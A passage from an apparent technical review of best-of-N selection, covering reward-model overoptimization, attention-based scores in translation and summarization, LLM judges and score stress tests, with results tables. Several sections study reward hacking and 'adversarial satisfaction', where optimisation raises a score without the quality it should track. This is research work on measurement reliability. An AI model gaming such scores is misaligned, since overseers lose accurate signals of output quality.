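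Kwa and colleagues also looked at the scores a seven-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests that heavy tails are not the usual cause when selection by a reward model goes wrong. They suspect dependence between error and quality instead.

### What happened with reward models

The clearest evidence that selection can go too far comes from reward models. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. Then they used each small model to pick the highest-scoring output from up to 60,000 candidates per prompt, and checked that output's gold score.

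The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score used for selection kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The formula peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. Gao and colleagues fitted it on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

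Simple independent noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise selection would still raise quality along with error. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

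More recent experiments show the same pattern when quality is measured by accuracy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B. On school mathematics problems, the answer chosen by a reward model was correct 79.3 percent of the time at the best number of candidates and 71.5 percent with 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

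Theory explains why a good average is no protection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a score by its average squared error on the model's ordinary outputs. They prove that best-of-N eventually gets worse as N grows, and that no method of selection can always avoid a loss of

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is that average squared error and $C$ measures how much likelier selection must make the good outputs. For example, if the aim is to return something from the best 1 percent of outputs, $C$ is 100. A typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 can then cost at least 0.25. This is a worst case, in which the errors fall exactly where they do most harm.

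True quality under best-of-N doesn't always decline as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, it changes direction at most once, so it might rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

A robot experiment showed a mixture of these patterns. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short sequences of movements, then used a simulator with deliberately added errors to choose one by predicted safety and progress. Averaged over 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of safely completed tasks from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. With an exact simulator, the share was 49.8 percent. But in a banana-placing task, chosen because it showed the problem strongly, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 50 doubled the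 share of attempts with a safety violation from 40 to 80 percent.

Khattar and colleagues also tried a rule that rejected every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. In one set of decisions, the rule still picked 95 unsafe movements with 5 candidates and 161 with 75 candidates. The simulator had wrongly predicted that these movements were safe, so no filter that relies on the same predictions can remove them. Similarly, requiring a minimum share of attention on the article can't remove a worthless summary that has a high share.

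### Remedies

Using fewer candidates is the simplest remedy. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, finds the best number of candidates using a sample of outputs whose score and true quality developers know. The search is easy because true quality has at most one peak as the number of candidates increases. But the method needs quality labels, which people often use attention scores to avoid collecting.

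Another option is to choose less strictly. Soft best-of-N picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is its score. A $\lambda$ of 0 gives a random choice, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' simulations, the score misled only among its top 5 percent of outputs, and a well-chosen $\lambda$ improved quality by about 10 percent over strict selection from around 50 candidates upward. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse the same rule and stress how much best-of-N depends on the quality of the score.

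In the robot experiment, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent for one kind of simulator error, but only from 44.5 to 45.8 percent for another. Khattar and colleagues also refitted the balance between safety and progress, which improved results in some tasks and worsened them in others.

Yu and colleagues instead penalise unusual candidates. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. A candidate with a large prediction error is probably unlike those answers, so they subtract the error from its score. With 512 candidates, the penalty raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. It raised accuracy on BigBench-Hard from 1.7 to 11.0 percent, still well below the peak of 18.5. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer did better on BigBench-Hard, at 22.1 percent.

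Huang and colleagues' remedy also limits how strongly selection can favour an output, and they prove that its results don't get worse with more candidates. Yu and colleagues consider this remedy too conservative because it also holds back good answers that are slightly unusual.

A developer could try the same penalty on summaries with unusual attention patterns, but none of these studies used an attention score. The penalty would miss any fault common enough to look typical.

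### Choosing the head is also selection

The winner's curse applies to choosing attention heads as well as outputs. Suppose each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B picks the right answer to 30 percent of questions, independently of the others, and a developer tests them all on 100 questions. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the highest of the 1,024 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The top head will therefore score about 45 percent, 15 points above its true accuracy. On new questions it will be right 30 percent of the time, like the others.

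Luck can also hide a better head. A head that really picked the right answer 40 percent of the time would usually score lower than at least one of the others. With 1,000 questions, the margin due to luck shrinks to about 5 points, and the better head would nearly always score highest.

Heads in a real model are not independent, which reduces the margin the best one gains by chance. Trying different layers, ways of averaging and versions of the score increases it again. Choosing the head on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another gives an unbiased estimate for similar questions, but the better the head scored during the search, the more of its advantage is likely to disappear on the second set.

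### Ranking within one prompt

The $r$ in the formula for the gain is the correlation among candidates for the same prompt. It can be much lower than the correlation over a whole dataset, which also reflects differences between easy and hard prompts, as a pooled AUROC does. Landesberg (2026) measured this gap for language models that grade answers with a number, in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*.

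In the main test, GPT-5 graded four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between its grades and the reference labels was 0.47 across all answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the grades and 81 percent of the variation in the labels, and those differences don't help to choose among answers to the same prompt. Choosing by the grades achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

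Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on about 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

In the jointly normal model, the share of the possible gain that selection achieves equals the correlation within prompts, and the shares in the table are close to that. The formula therefore seems to be a reasonable guide for small pools, although four candidates are too few to reveal most rare faults.

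Rescaling the grades to match the labels better on average raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent but left the gain from selection almost unchanged, as expected, since rescaling doesn't change which answer to a prompt ranks highest. Adding deliberately bad answers to the test also raised the overall correlation, from 0.47 to 0.82, without making the judge any better at separating similar answers.

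Attention scores would avoid part of GPT-5's weakness because they vary continuously and rarely tie. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same grade in 67 percent of comparisons. But the four answers came from different models or instructions, and samples from one model are usually more alike. In a small pilot with 24 prompts and repeated samples from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2 percent of the possible gain.

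Attention scores could easily show the same gap. Van Dijk's attention measure predicted correct answers fairly well from the prompt alone, which is identical for all candidates. Anyone who wants to use an attention score for selection should therefore report its correlation within prompts and the quality of the selected outputs, not just a pooled AUROC.

### Four degrees of pressure

Choosing once among a fixed model's outputs puts the least pressure on a score. The model computes its attention weights the same way whether or not its outputs are ranked, so it can't adapt to the score. If the winning output is worthless, it scored high by accident, which is called spurious satisfaction. Selection can only find faults that the model already produces, and with few candidates it is unlikely to find the rare ones.

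Fine-tuning a model on the winners passes the effects of selection on to the model. Llama 2's developers did this with best-of-N outputs, according to Beirami and colleagues. In the illustration above, a model that perfectly imitated the winners of 16 would produce the fault 28 percent of the time, up from 2 percent. Choosing among 16 of its outputs would then return a faulty one 99 percent of the time, the same as choosing among 256 outputs of the original model. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters that compute attention, so the score may no longer relate to quality as it did when the developer tested it.

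Reinforcement learning on the score makes high-scoring outputs more likely, then repeats this with samples from the changed model, often thousands of times. This can produce text that the original model would almost never write. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-N it grows only with the logarithm of N. Reinforcement learning diverged much more for the same change in quality, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their results were more similar at equal scores from the small reward model, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score before that score declined.

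The strongest pressure comes from sending gradients through the score. Attention weights are a smooth function of the model's parameters, so training can calculate how each parameter affects the score and adjust the queries and keys to raise it, even if the text stays the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained classifiers to have different attention weights but nearly the same predictions, which shows that this is possible, at least in small models. A high score produced this way, without the property it should indicate, is a case of adversarial satisfaction. Scores from a separate reward model are harder to raise this way, because the language model can affect them only through the text it writes.

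## Experiments that pick outputs by attention

Machine translation researchers were choosing outputs by attention before large language models existed. The translation models of 2016 had a single attention layer linking each word of the translation to the words of the source sentence, so developers could treat the attention weights as a rough record of which source words the model had already translated.

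### Covering every word of the source

These models sometimes left out part of a sentence. One cause was that they ranked translations by probability, and every added word lowers the probability of the whole, which gives short translations an advantage. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes two corrections. The system uses beam search, which builds several translations at once, word by word, and keeps only the highest-scoring ones at each step, usually 8 to 12. It ranks translations by

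$$s(Y,X) = \frac{\log P(Y \mid X)}{lp(Y)} + \beta \sum_i \log\Big(\min\Big(\sum_j p_{i,j},\ 1\Big)\Big)$$

where $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of translation $Y$ for sentence $X$, $lp(Y)$ is a number that grows with the translation's length, and $p_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that translated word $j$ gives to source word $i$. The last term is the coverage penalty. A source word costs nothing if its weights add up to 1 or more over the whole translation. If they add up to 0.5, the word contributes log 0.5, or −0.69, which a $\beta$ of 0.2 scales down to −0.14.

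Google's developers tried many settings of the length correction and the coverage penalty on English-to-French translation. BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, was 30.3 with neither, at most 31.2 with the length correction alone, and 31.4 with the coverage penalty alone. Using both didn't raise it further, and the strongest setting of both lowered it to 27.2.

The coverage penalty is partly a length correction. Each translated word distributes a total attention weight of 1 over the source, so a 15-word translation distributes 15. If the source has 20 words, some must receive less than 1, however good the translation is. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports that a coverage penalty added nothing once the length penalty was large enough. The gain of 1.1 points is therefore weak evidence that attention detected missing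 content. The gain also shrank to 0.2 points after Google trained the model further by reinforcement learning. The developers attribute this to the model having learned by then to attend to the whole sentence.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Coverage-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, tested Google's penalty with 10, 100 and 500 translations in the beam. They also proposed a coverage score of their own:

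$$c = \sum_i \log \max\Big(\sum_j a_{i,j},\ \beta\Big)$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is again an attention weight, but $\beta$ is now a floor on each source word's total. The total is not capped at 1, so a source word that needs several words in translation can keep adding to the score. Li and colleagues applied this score at every step of the search but applied Google's penalty only to the final ranking. The table gives BLEU for Chinese-to-English translation.

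| Ranking | 10 translations | 100 translations | 500 translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | 30.91 | 28.48 | 17.95 |
| Probability with length correction | 32.32 | 31.97 | 30.81 |
| Probability with Google's coverage penalty | 31.84 | 30.82 | 28.82 |
| Probability with the new coverage score | 32.24 | 32.71 | 32.77 |

As the beam grew, quality fell by 3 points with Google's penalty and by 13 points with probability alone, because a wider search finds very short translations that the model rates as likely. With 500 translations in the beam, the translations chosen by probability alone averaged 16 words, compared with 25 under the new coverage score. The decline came from the probabilities rather than from selecting too hard on attention, and the attention term slowed it. For English-to-German translation, where length was less of a problem, BLEU with Google's penalty hardly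 changed (23.27, 23.65 and 23.46).

Putting too much weight on attention lowered BLEU, though. On the Chinese development set, BLEU was 39.1 when the coverage score made up 60 percent of the combined score. At 90 percent it dropped to 35.1, below the 37.6 for probability alone. These results apply only loosely to best-of-N, because a beam of 500 contains the most likely translations the search found, not 500 random samples.

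### Confidence from the shape of attention

Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, built a score from attention alone, with no probabilities. Its coverage part is

$$CDP = -\frac{1}{J} \sum_j \log\Big(1 + \big(1 - \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\big)^2\Big)$$

where $J$ is the number of source words and $\alpha_{ji}$ is the weight that translated word $i$ gives to source word $j$. This is 0 when every source word receives a total of exactly 1, and it penalizes too much attention as well as too little. A source word with a total of 0.2 and one with a total of 1.8 both cost 0.49 before averaging.

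Their other measure penalizes scattered attention, which they call absentmindedness:

$$AP_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{I} \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_{ji} \log \alpha_{ji}$$

It is 0 if each of the $I$ translated words attends to a single source word, and it becomes more negative as attention spreads. (The paper prints this formula with a minus sign in front, but the values it reports are negative.) A matching term measures how widely each source word's attention spreads over the translation. The confidence score is the sum of all three terms.

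For a Latvian sentence about traffic accidents, one model produced a translation about the "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue", which scored −5.85. "He was a good man with a broad heart", a fair translation of another sentence, scored −2.02. But over 200 sentences in each direction, the score agreed poorly with human judges who compared translations from two systems. Where the judges had a preference, the translation they preferred had the better score in about 54 percent of pairs from English to Latvian and about 42 percent from Latvian to English. Choosing at random would give 50 percent.

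Rikters and Fishel suspect that the score penalizes free translations, in which some words have no clear counterpart. Their example is a translated sentence about a man who had moved to San Francisco and died. The judges rated it highly, but it received a low score. The translation also left out that he was a chef and that someone found him in the stairwell of a mall, so the low score may have been partly justified.

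They then used the score to choose between the two systems' translations of each sentence, so N was always 2. The table gives BLEU on the same small samples.

| Direction | Weaker system | Stronger system | Chosen by attention | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Latvian | 13.74 | 13.80 | 14.79 | 15.12 |
| Latvian to English | 11.09 | 12.64 | 12.65 | 13.24 |
| English to German | 18.89 | 22.35 | 20.19 | 23.86 |
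| German to English | 26.07 | 30.53 | 27.06 | 34.26 |

Choosing by attention added a point when the two systems were equally good. When one system was clearly better, choosing by attention scored 2 to 3.5 points lower than always using that system. Rikters and Fishel explain that a badly trained system can be more confident about a bad translation than a good system is about a decent one. Best-of-N avoids this problem if all the candidates come from one model.

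The score worked somewhat better for cleaning training data. Rikters and Fishel translated millions of sentences by machine, discarded the half with the lowest confidence and trained new systems on the rest. Compared with keeping everything, this raised BLEU in three of four translation directions, with changes on the test sets ranging from −0.7 to +1.0 points. Filtering with a separate language model raised BLEU in all four.

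### Translations that ignore the source

Kobayashi and colleagues showed that raw attention weights are a poor measure of how much each token adds to a layer's output. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, therefore used ALTI+, which splits the output of each transformer layer into one part per token and tracks the parts through the network. They scored each translation by the share of it that comes from the source sentence rather than from the words already translated. A low share should indicate hallucinations, meaning translations with content unrelated to the source.

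They tested the score on 3,415 German-to-English translations that professional annotators had labeled, 323 of them as hallucinations. For translations completely unrelated to the source, its AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.935 for the translation's probability. For hallucinations of all kinds, the AUROCs were much closer, at 0.849 and 0.830.

To repair bad translations, Dale and colleagues generated ten new ones for each sentence, switching off random parts of the network each time, and kept the one that scored highest. They compared scoring by source contribution with scoring by two external models: COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality, and LaBSE, which measures whether two sentences in different languages have similar meanings. The table shows the quality of the chosen translations according to COMET, which also uses a human translation. Each column covers 150 sentences, grouped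 by what was wrong with the original translation.

| Chosen by | Fully unrelated | Partly unrelated | Other errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original translation kept | −1.23 | −0.97 | −0.59 | 0.27 |
| Source contribution | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| COMET-QE | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.14 | 0.35 |
| LaBSE | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.26 | 0.39 |

The large improvements in the left-hand columns don't prove much, because almost any new translation would beat one that ignores the source. The comparison between scores is more informative. Source contribution matched COMET-QE on the worst failures but was much weaker on ordinary errors, and it slightly lowered the quality of translations that were already correct. (COMET-QE is closely related to COMET, which may flatter it here.)

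Human annotators confirmed most of this on 200 sentences. Choosing by any of the three scores cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, with no significant difference between source contribution and COMET-QE. COMET-QE left fewer other errors, and LaBSE did best overall. Dale and colleagues also found that quality kept rising with more than ten candidates, but they don't say which score they used to choose among them.

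Among the eight summaries of a news article, a score like this would probably identify one that was unrelated to the article. It would be much less useful for finding the summary with one wrong figure, because that summary still takes most of its content from the source.

### Choosing a summary eight tokens at a time

Chuang and colleagues ran the most complete test of attention as a selection score in a language model. For each attention head, they compute the lookback ratio:

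$$LR = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

$A_{\text{context}}$ is the average weight per token on the article, and $A_{\text{new}}$ is the average per token on the summary so far. If a head puts 0.6 of its weight on a 1,000-token article and 0.4 on the 50 tokens already written, the averages are 0.0006 and 0.008, and the ratio is 0.07. With the same split after 100 tokens of summary, the ratio is 0.13. So the ratio rises as the summary grows, even if the head's split stays the same. This rise doesn't distort the choice between candidates for the same position, because it affects them all equally.

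Averaging each head's ratio over a short stretch of text gives a list $\bar{v}$ of 1,024 numbers for Llama-2-7B. A logistic regression converts the list into a probability that the text is accurate:

$$P = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{v} + b)$$

where $w$ holds one coefficient per head, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To fit the coefficients, Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the unsupported passages in 1,000 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. About half of the summaries contained at least one.

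The model then writes new summaries eight tokens at a time. At each step it samples eight continuations, and the program appends the one with the highest probability of being accurate. A 100-token summary takes 13 of these choices, so the selection is stronger than an N of 8 suggests. Each choice can add up to 1.20 to the KL divergence from the model's normal output, for a total of up to 15.7, while a single choice among a million finished summaries could add at most 12.8. The actual divergence is surely lower than the limit, because many of the eight continuations will be alike.

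The table shows the percentage of correct outputs on 1,000 articles from XSum, another news dataset, and on 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, where the model reads three documents before answering. Every classifier except the large text classifier was trained on the same CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

| Continuation chosen by | XSum | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (most probable token each time) | 49.0 | 71.2 |
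| Hidden states, one of three layers | 47.5–48.9 | 73.0–73.9 |
| Small text classifier | 44.1 | 72.5 |
| Text classifier trained on 731,000 examples | 59.0 | 74.2 |
| Lookback ratios | 58.6 | 74.2 |

On XSum, choosing continuations by their lookback ratios reduced the number of faulty summaries from 510 to 414. The scores come from single runs, but the difference is too large to be luck. Chuang and colleagues did not test a random choice among the eight continuations. However, the hidden-state classifiers chose from continuations sampled in the same way and brought no improvement, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the result. On Natural Questions, the gain was smaller, and attention did barely better than hidden states.

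GPT-4o supplied the training labels and also graded the final summaries, so the classifier may have learned some of GPT-4o's habits. This risk seems limited, since people agreed with 97 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts in a sample of 70. A bigger problem is that GPT-4o checked only whether the article supported the summary, so a vague summary or one that copied a sentence from the article would pass. Selection did no obvious damage to quality on a separate set of conversations, where it raised the faithfulness rating from 6.08 to 6.27 out of 10 and left the overall quality rating at 5.10.

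Chuang and colleagues varied the length of the continuations but always sampled eight of them. The share of correct XSum summaries was 53.2 percent with 4 tokens per continuation, 58.6 percent with 8 and 57.7 percent with 16.

Chuang and colleagues also tested which heads the classifier needs. A classifier fitted to questions and tested on summaries had an AUROC of 0.85 with all the heads and 0.83 with only the 100 whose coefficients were largest in absolute value. With only the 100 most positive heads, for which more attention to the article predicts accuracy, the AUROC fell to 0.75. They suggest that the negative heads keep the summary consistent with itself, and so have to attend to what the model has already written. A plain total of attention on the article counts more attention from these heads as a sign of accuracy, although it predicts inaccuracy.

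The classifier was fitted to a smaller model with 1,024 heads, so reusing it on Llama-2-13B, which has 1,600, required a linear regression to estimate the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. Selection then improved XSum summaries by 3.2 points, a third of the gain on the smaller model, but a classifier fitted to summaries gave no significant gain on questions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

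The hidden-state classifiers had a higher AUROC than lookback ratios on familiar data but were the worse choice for selecting outputs. On eight-token stretches of held-out CNN and Daily Mail summaries, their AUROC was 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.85 for lookback ratios. When the same classifiers were applied to answers to questions, AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.59 for hidden states and to 0.66 for lookback ratios. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the hidden-state classifiers had overfitted, learning details of the training texts that don't apply elsewhere. Moving to a different set of news articles was apparently enough to make them useless for selection.

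Lookback ratios have done badly on unfamiliar data too. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) trained the same kind of classifier on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 outputs from six models in which people had marked the invented passages. They measured F1, which combines the share of invented tokens a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right, on a scale from 0 to 100. Lookback ratios scored 20.5 on answers to questions, 0.6 on descriptions of data and 0.0 on summaries. Another detector, which measures how the output's tokens attend to one another, scored 43 to 56.

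The zero is a reason to doubt that lookback ratios work as a general detector, but it doesn't test them for selection. Invented tokens are rare in RAGTruth, and Ogasa and Arase found that the lookback classifier had learned to call almost everything accurate. Such a classifier fails as a detector, but a selection score only has to rank candidates, and a classifier that gives one continuation a 97 percent chance of being accurate and another 92 percent can still rank them correctly. Ogasa and Arase also took the attention weights from Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B as it reread text that other models had written. Chuang and colleagues had avoided this because they expected a model's attention to be more meaningful when the model had written the text itself.

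Hidden states can work well for selection when the training and test data match. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, trained a small linear model called SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers to each. For every token $t$ of an answer, it reads the hidden states from all layers and produces a reward $r_t$ and a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the token counts. The selection score is the weighted average

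$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

Guo and colleagues tested it with 4, 16 and 64 candidates on 500 questions from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | 1 candidate | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 49.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.0 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 62.8 |

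The drop for Llama-3.2-3B amounts to five questions and could be due to chance. In 14 other comparisons, including school mathematics, code and common sense, accuracy rose or stayed level between 16 and 64 candidates. Accuracy did fall with some of the much larger reward models in the same tests. When Math-Shepherd-7B picked among Llama-3.2-3B's answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 54.8 percent with 4 candidates to 43.4 percent with 64, below the 53.0 percent for a single answer.

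So hidden states probably failed on XSum because of the training data, not because they are a poor signal. SWIFT was trained on six times as many questions for each dataset and was tested only on the dataset it was trained on. Guo and colleagues did not try attention, which might also have done better under those conditions. *TrajSelector* (2025) describes a related design that divides an answer into reasoning steps and has a small model score the hidden states of each step.

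### One head, eight chains of reasoning

Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues, in *Think, Align, Select*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, use a single attention head and no classifier. Their selection score is the query-key score

$$S = q_{\text{answer}} \cdot k_{\text{problem}}$$

where $q_{\text{answer}}$ is the head's query at the last token of the candidate and $k_{\text{problem}}$ is its key at the line break after the problem. They chose these tokens because, in their view, such tokens collect the meaning of the text before them and have little meaning of their own.

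The softmax converts query-key scores into attention weights using only the differences between the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 12, 11 and 10. A candidate can therefore be chosen for its much higher query-key score even though the head gives the problem no more attention. The raw score has the advantage that it doesn't shrink just because a long answer adds more tokens to share the attention. But it has no upper limit, and in Llama models it also depends on the distance between the two tokens, so length can still affect it.

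Obozov and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to generate eight chains of reasoning for each problem in two benchmarks: MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, and their own variant of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which consists of very hard expert questions. They kept only the problems with both correct and incorrect chains, which left 259 from MATH-500 and 182 from the HLE variant. On separate calibration problems, they found the attention head whose score most often picked a correct chain. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method chose a correct chain.

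| Method | MATH-500 | HLE variant |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| Query-key score, head chosen on MATH-500 | 53.8 | 31.6 |
| Query-key score, head chosen on the HLE variant | 40.2 | 33.3 |

Unlike the correlational studies, this design compares answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. The 21.8-point gain on MATH-500 is also far too large to be luck in 259 problems, provided the calibration problems were really separate.

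It overstates the practical benefit, though. Selection makes no difference when all eight chains are right or all are wrong, so the gain over the full 500 problems would be about 11 points. The paper also gives no figure for choosing a chain at random, and voting may do particularly badly on problems the model often gets wrong.

The gain on MATH-500 shrank to 8.2 points when the head was chosen on the HLE variant. On the HLE variant, even a head chosen for that benchmark beat the vote by only about three problems. Some loss is normal after picking the best of 1,024 heads, but lucky calibration doesn't explain why a head that did well on new MATH-500 problems didn't help on the HLE variant. The score seems to reflect something specific to competition mathematics, or perhaps to how this model writes solutions to competition problems.

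In a related test, Obozov and colleagues used query-key scores to choose answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. When the models had to answer immediately, choosing by score was more accurate than the model's own answer for all eight models, in one case by 49 percent to 17 percent. When the models reasoned first, it was less accurate than the written answer for five of the eight. The advantage over immediate answers is therefore weak evidence that the scores would help models that reason at length.

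### Selection by attention to an image

Several recent methods apply the same idea to models that answer questions about images. Usman and colleagues' score, the average share of attention on the image, is the simplest. *LookBack* (2026), which is unrelated to Lookback Lens, combines each token's probability with a measure of how strongly the token interacts with the image. It gives more weight to tokens for which the image matters, and it needs no training or extra runs of the model. It includes the probabilities to keep an implausible answer from winning just because it refers to the image a lot.

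*Attention to details, logits to truth* (2026) describes a beam search that is close in spirit to Google's. At each step, it adds up the attention weights that the latest token gives to the image, averages the total over a range of middle layers or whichever layers handle most of the visual information, and mixes the result into the scores for the next token:

$$p(y_{k+1}) \leftarrow \beta\, p(y_{k+1}) + (1-\beta)\, \gamma\, V(y_k)$$

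Here $V(y_k)$ is the attention that token $y_k$ gives to the image, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set its influence. The added term is the same for every possible next token of a given answer, so it doesn't change how those tokens rank, only which of the competing answers are kept. Unlike the coverage penalty, it has no cap for each part of the source, so an answer can get the full bonus by attending to one patch of the image repeatedly.

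### How many candidates the tests used

| Selection score | Candidates | Tests with other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coverage penalty | 8–12 | 10, 100 and 500, by Li and colleagues |
| Attention confidence (Rikters and Fishel) | 2 | None |
| Source contribution (Dale and colleagues) | 10 | More than 10, with an unnamed score |
| Lookback ratios (Chuang and colleagues) | 8 at each step | None |
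| Query-key score (Obozov and colleagues) | 8 | None |
| Hidden states (Guo and colleagues) | 4, 16 and 64 | Included |

The only clear test of how an attention score performs as the number of candidates grows is from 2018. It used translation models that predate the transformer, and its score combined attention with probability. The two main experiments on language models used only eight candidates. If one chain of reasoning in a thousand had a fault that made the score always select it, this would affect about 0.8 percent of choices among eight chains, or two of the 259 MATH-500 problems, and nobody would notice. With 64 chains, it would affect 6 percent.

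Lookback ratios have had a somewhat harder test, because each summary involves repeated choices and faults can accumulate. A 100-token summary requires about 104 sampled continuations, so a fault in one continuation per thousand would end up in roughly 10 percent of the summaries. Accuracy still rose by 9.6 points, so a common fault that adds false statements is unlikely. Faults that leave a summary accurate but useless could still be common, because they would not lower accuracy.

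## Tests of what the selection score responds to

Choosing by lookback ratios or query-key scores sometimes produced better outputs, but those experiments could not show why. The scores might have measured how much the model used the source, or something correlated with that, such as a familiar style. A test can destroy the property the score is supposed to measure, leave the candidates unchanged, and repeat the selection. If the selected outputs are as good as before, selection did not need that property.

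Researchers have run such tests on output probabilities and reward models, but less often on attention scores. One old translation score, however, failed in a way that shows what to look for.

### Scoring reasoning after breaking its connections

*Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested three scores calculated from a model's next-token probabilities rather than its attention weights. Log-likelihood is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, and self-certainty measures how far those probabilities are from an even spread. Developers who select outputs by these scores assume a model is more confident when its reasoning is sound.

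Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini each wrote ten solutions to every question in five benchmarks, which covered mathematics (MATH-500 and GSM8K), logic (LogiQA and AR-LSAT) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). Kim and Kim then recomputed the scores in ways that broke the links between reasoning steps. The solutions and their final answers stayed the same, so the new scores could change only which solution was selected.

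The first method blocks attention between steps while computing the score. For log-likelihood, this gives

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_k \sum_l \log p\left(s^k_l \mid x,\ s^k_{<l}\right)$$

where $x$ is the question, $s^k_l$ is token $l$ of step $k$, $s^k_{<l}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the same step, and $n$ is the total number of tokens. A step such as "so x is 7" gets its score without the equation it came from. A harsher version hides the question as well. Kim and Kim also shuffled the sentences, and in another test they had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model too small to follow much of the reasoning, compute the scores. The table gives the percentage of correct winners, averaged over the benchmarks.

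| How the score was computed | Qwen | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 51.8 | 32.0 | 32.4 |
| Each step separately | 50.0 | 29.7 | 32.1 |
| Each step separately, question hidden | 49.4 | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Sentences shuffled | 50.1 | 30.1 | 34.6 |
| By the small model | 46.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Most of the changes are small, and shuffling even helped with Phi's solutions. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly reward fluent sentences and familiar answer formats. This is a reasonable reading, though they didn't test it by making the sentences clumsy while keeping the logic intact.

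There were exceptions. With the small scorer, Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 52.0 to 32.8 percent, or 38 fewer correct answers out of 198. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 46.2 to 36.8 percent.

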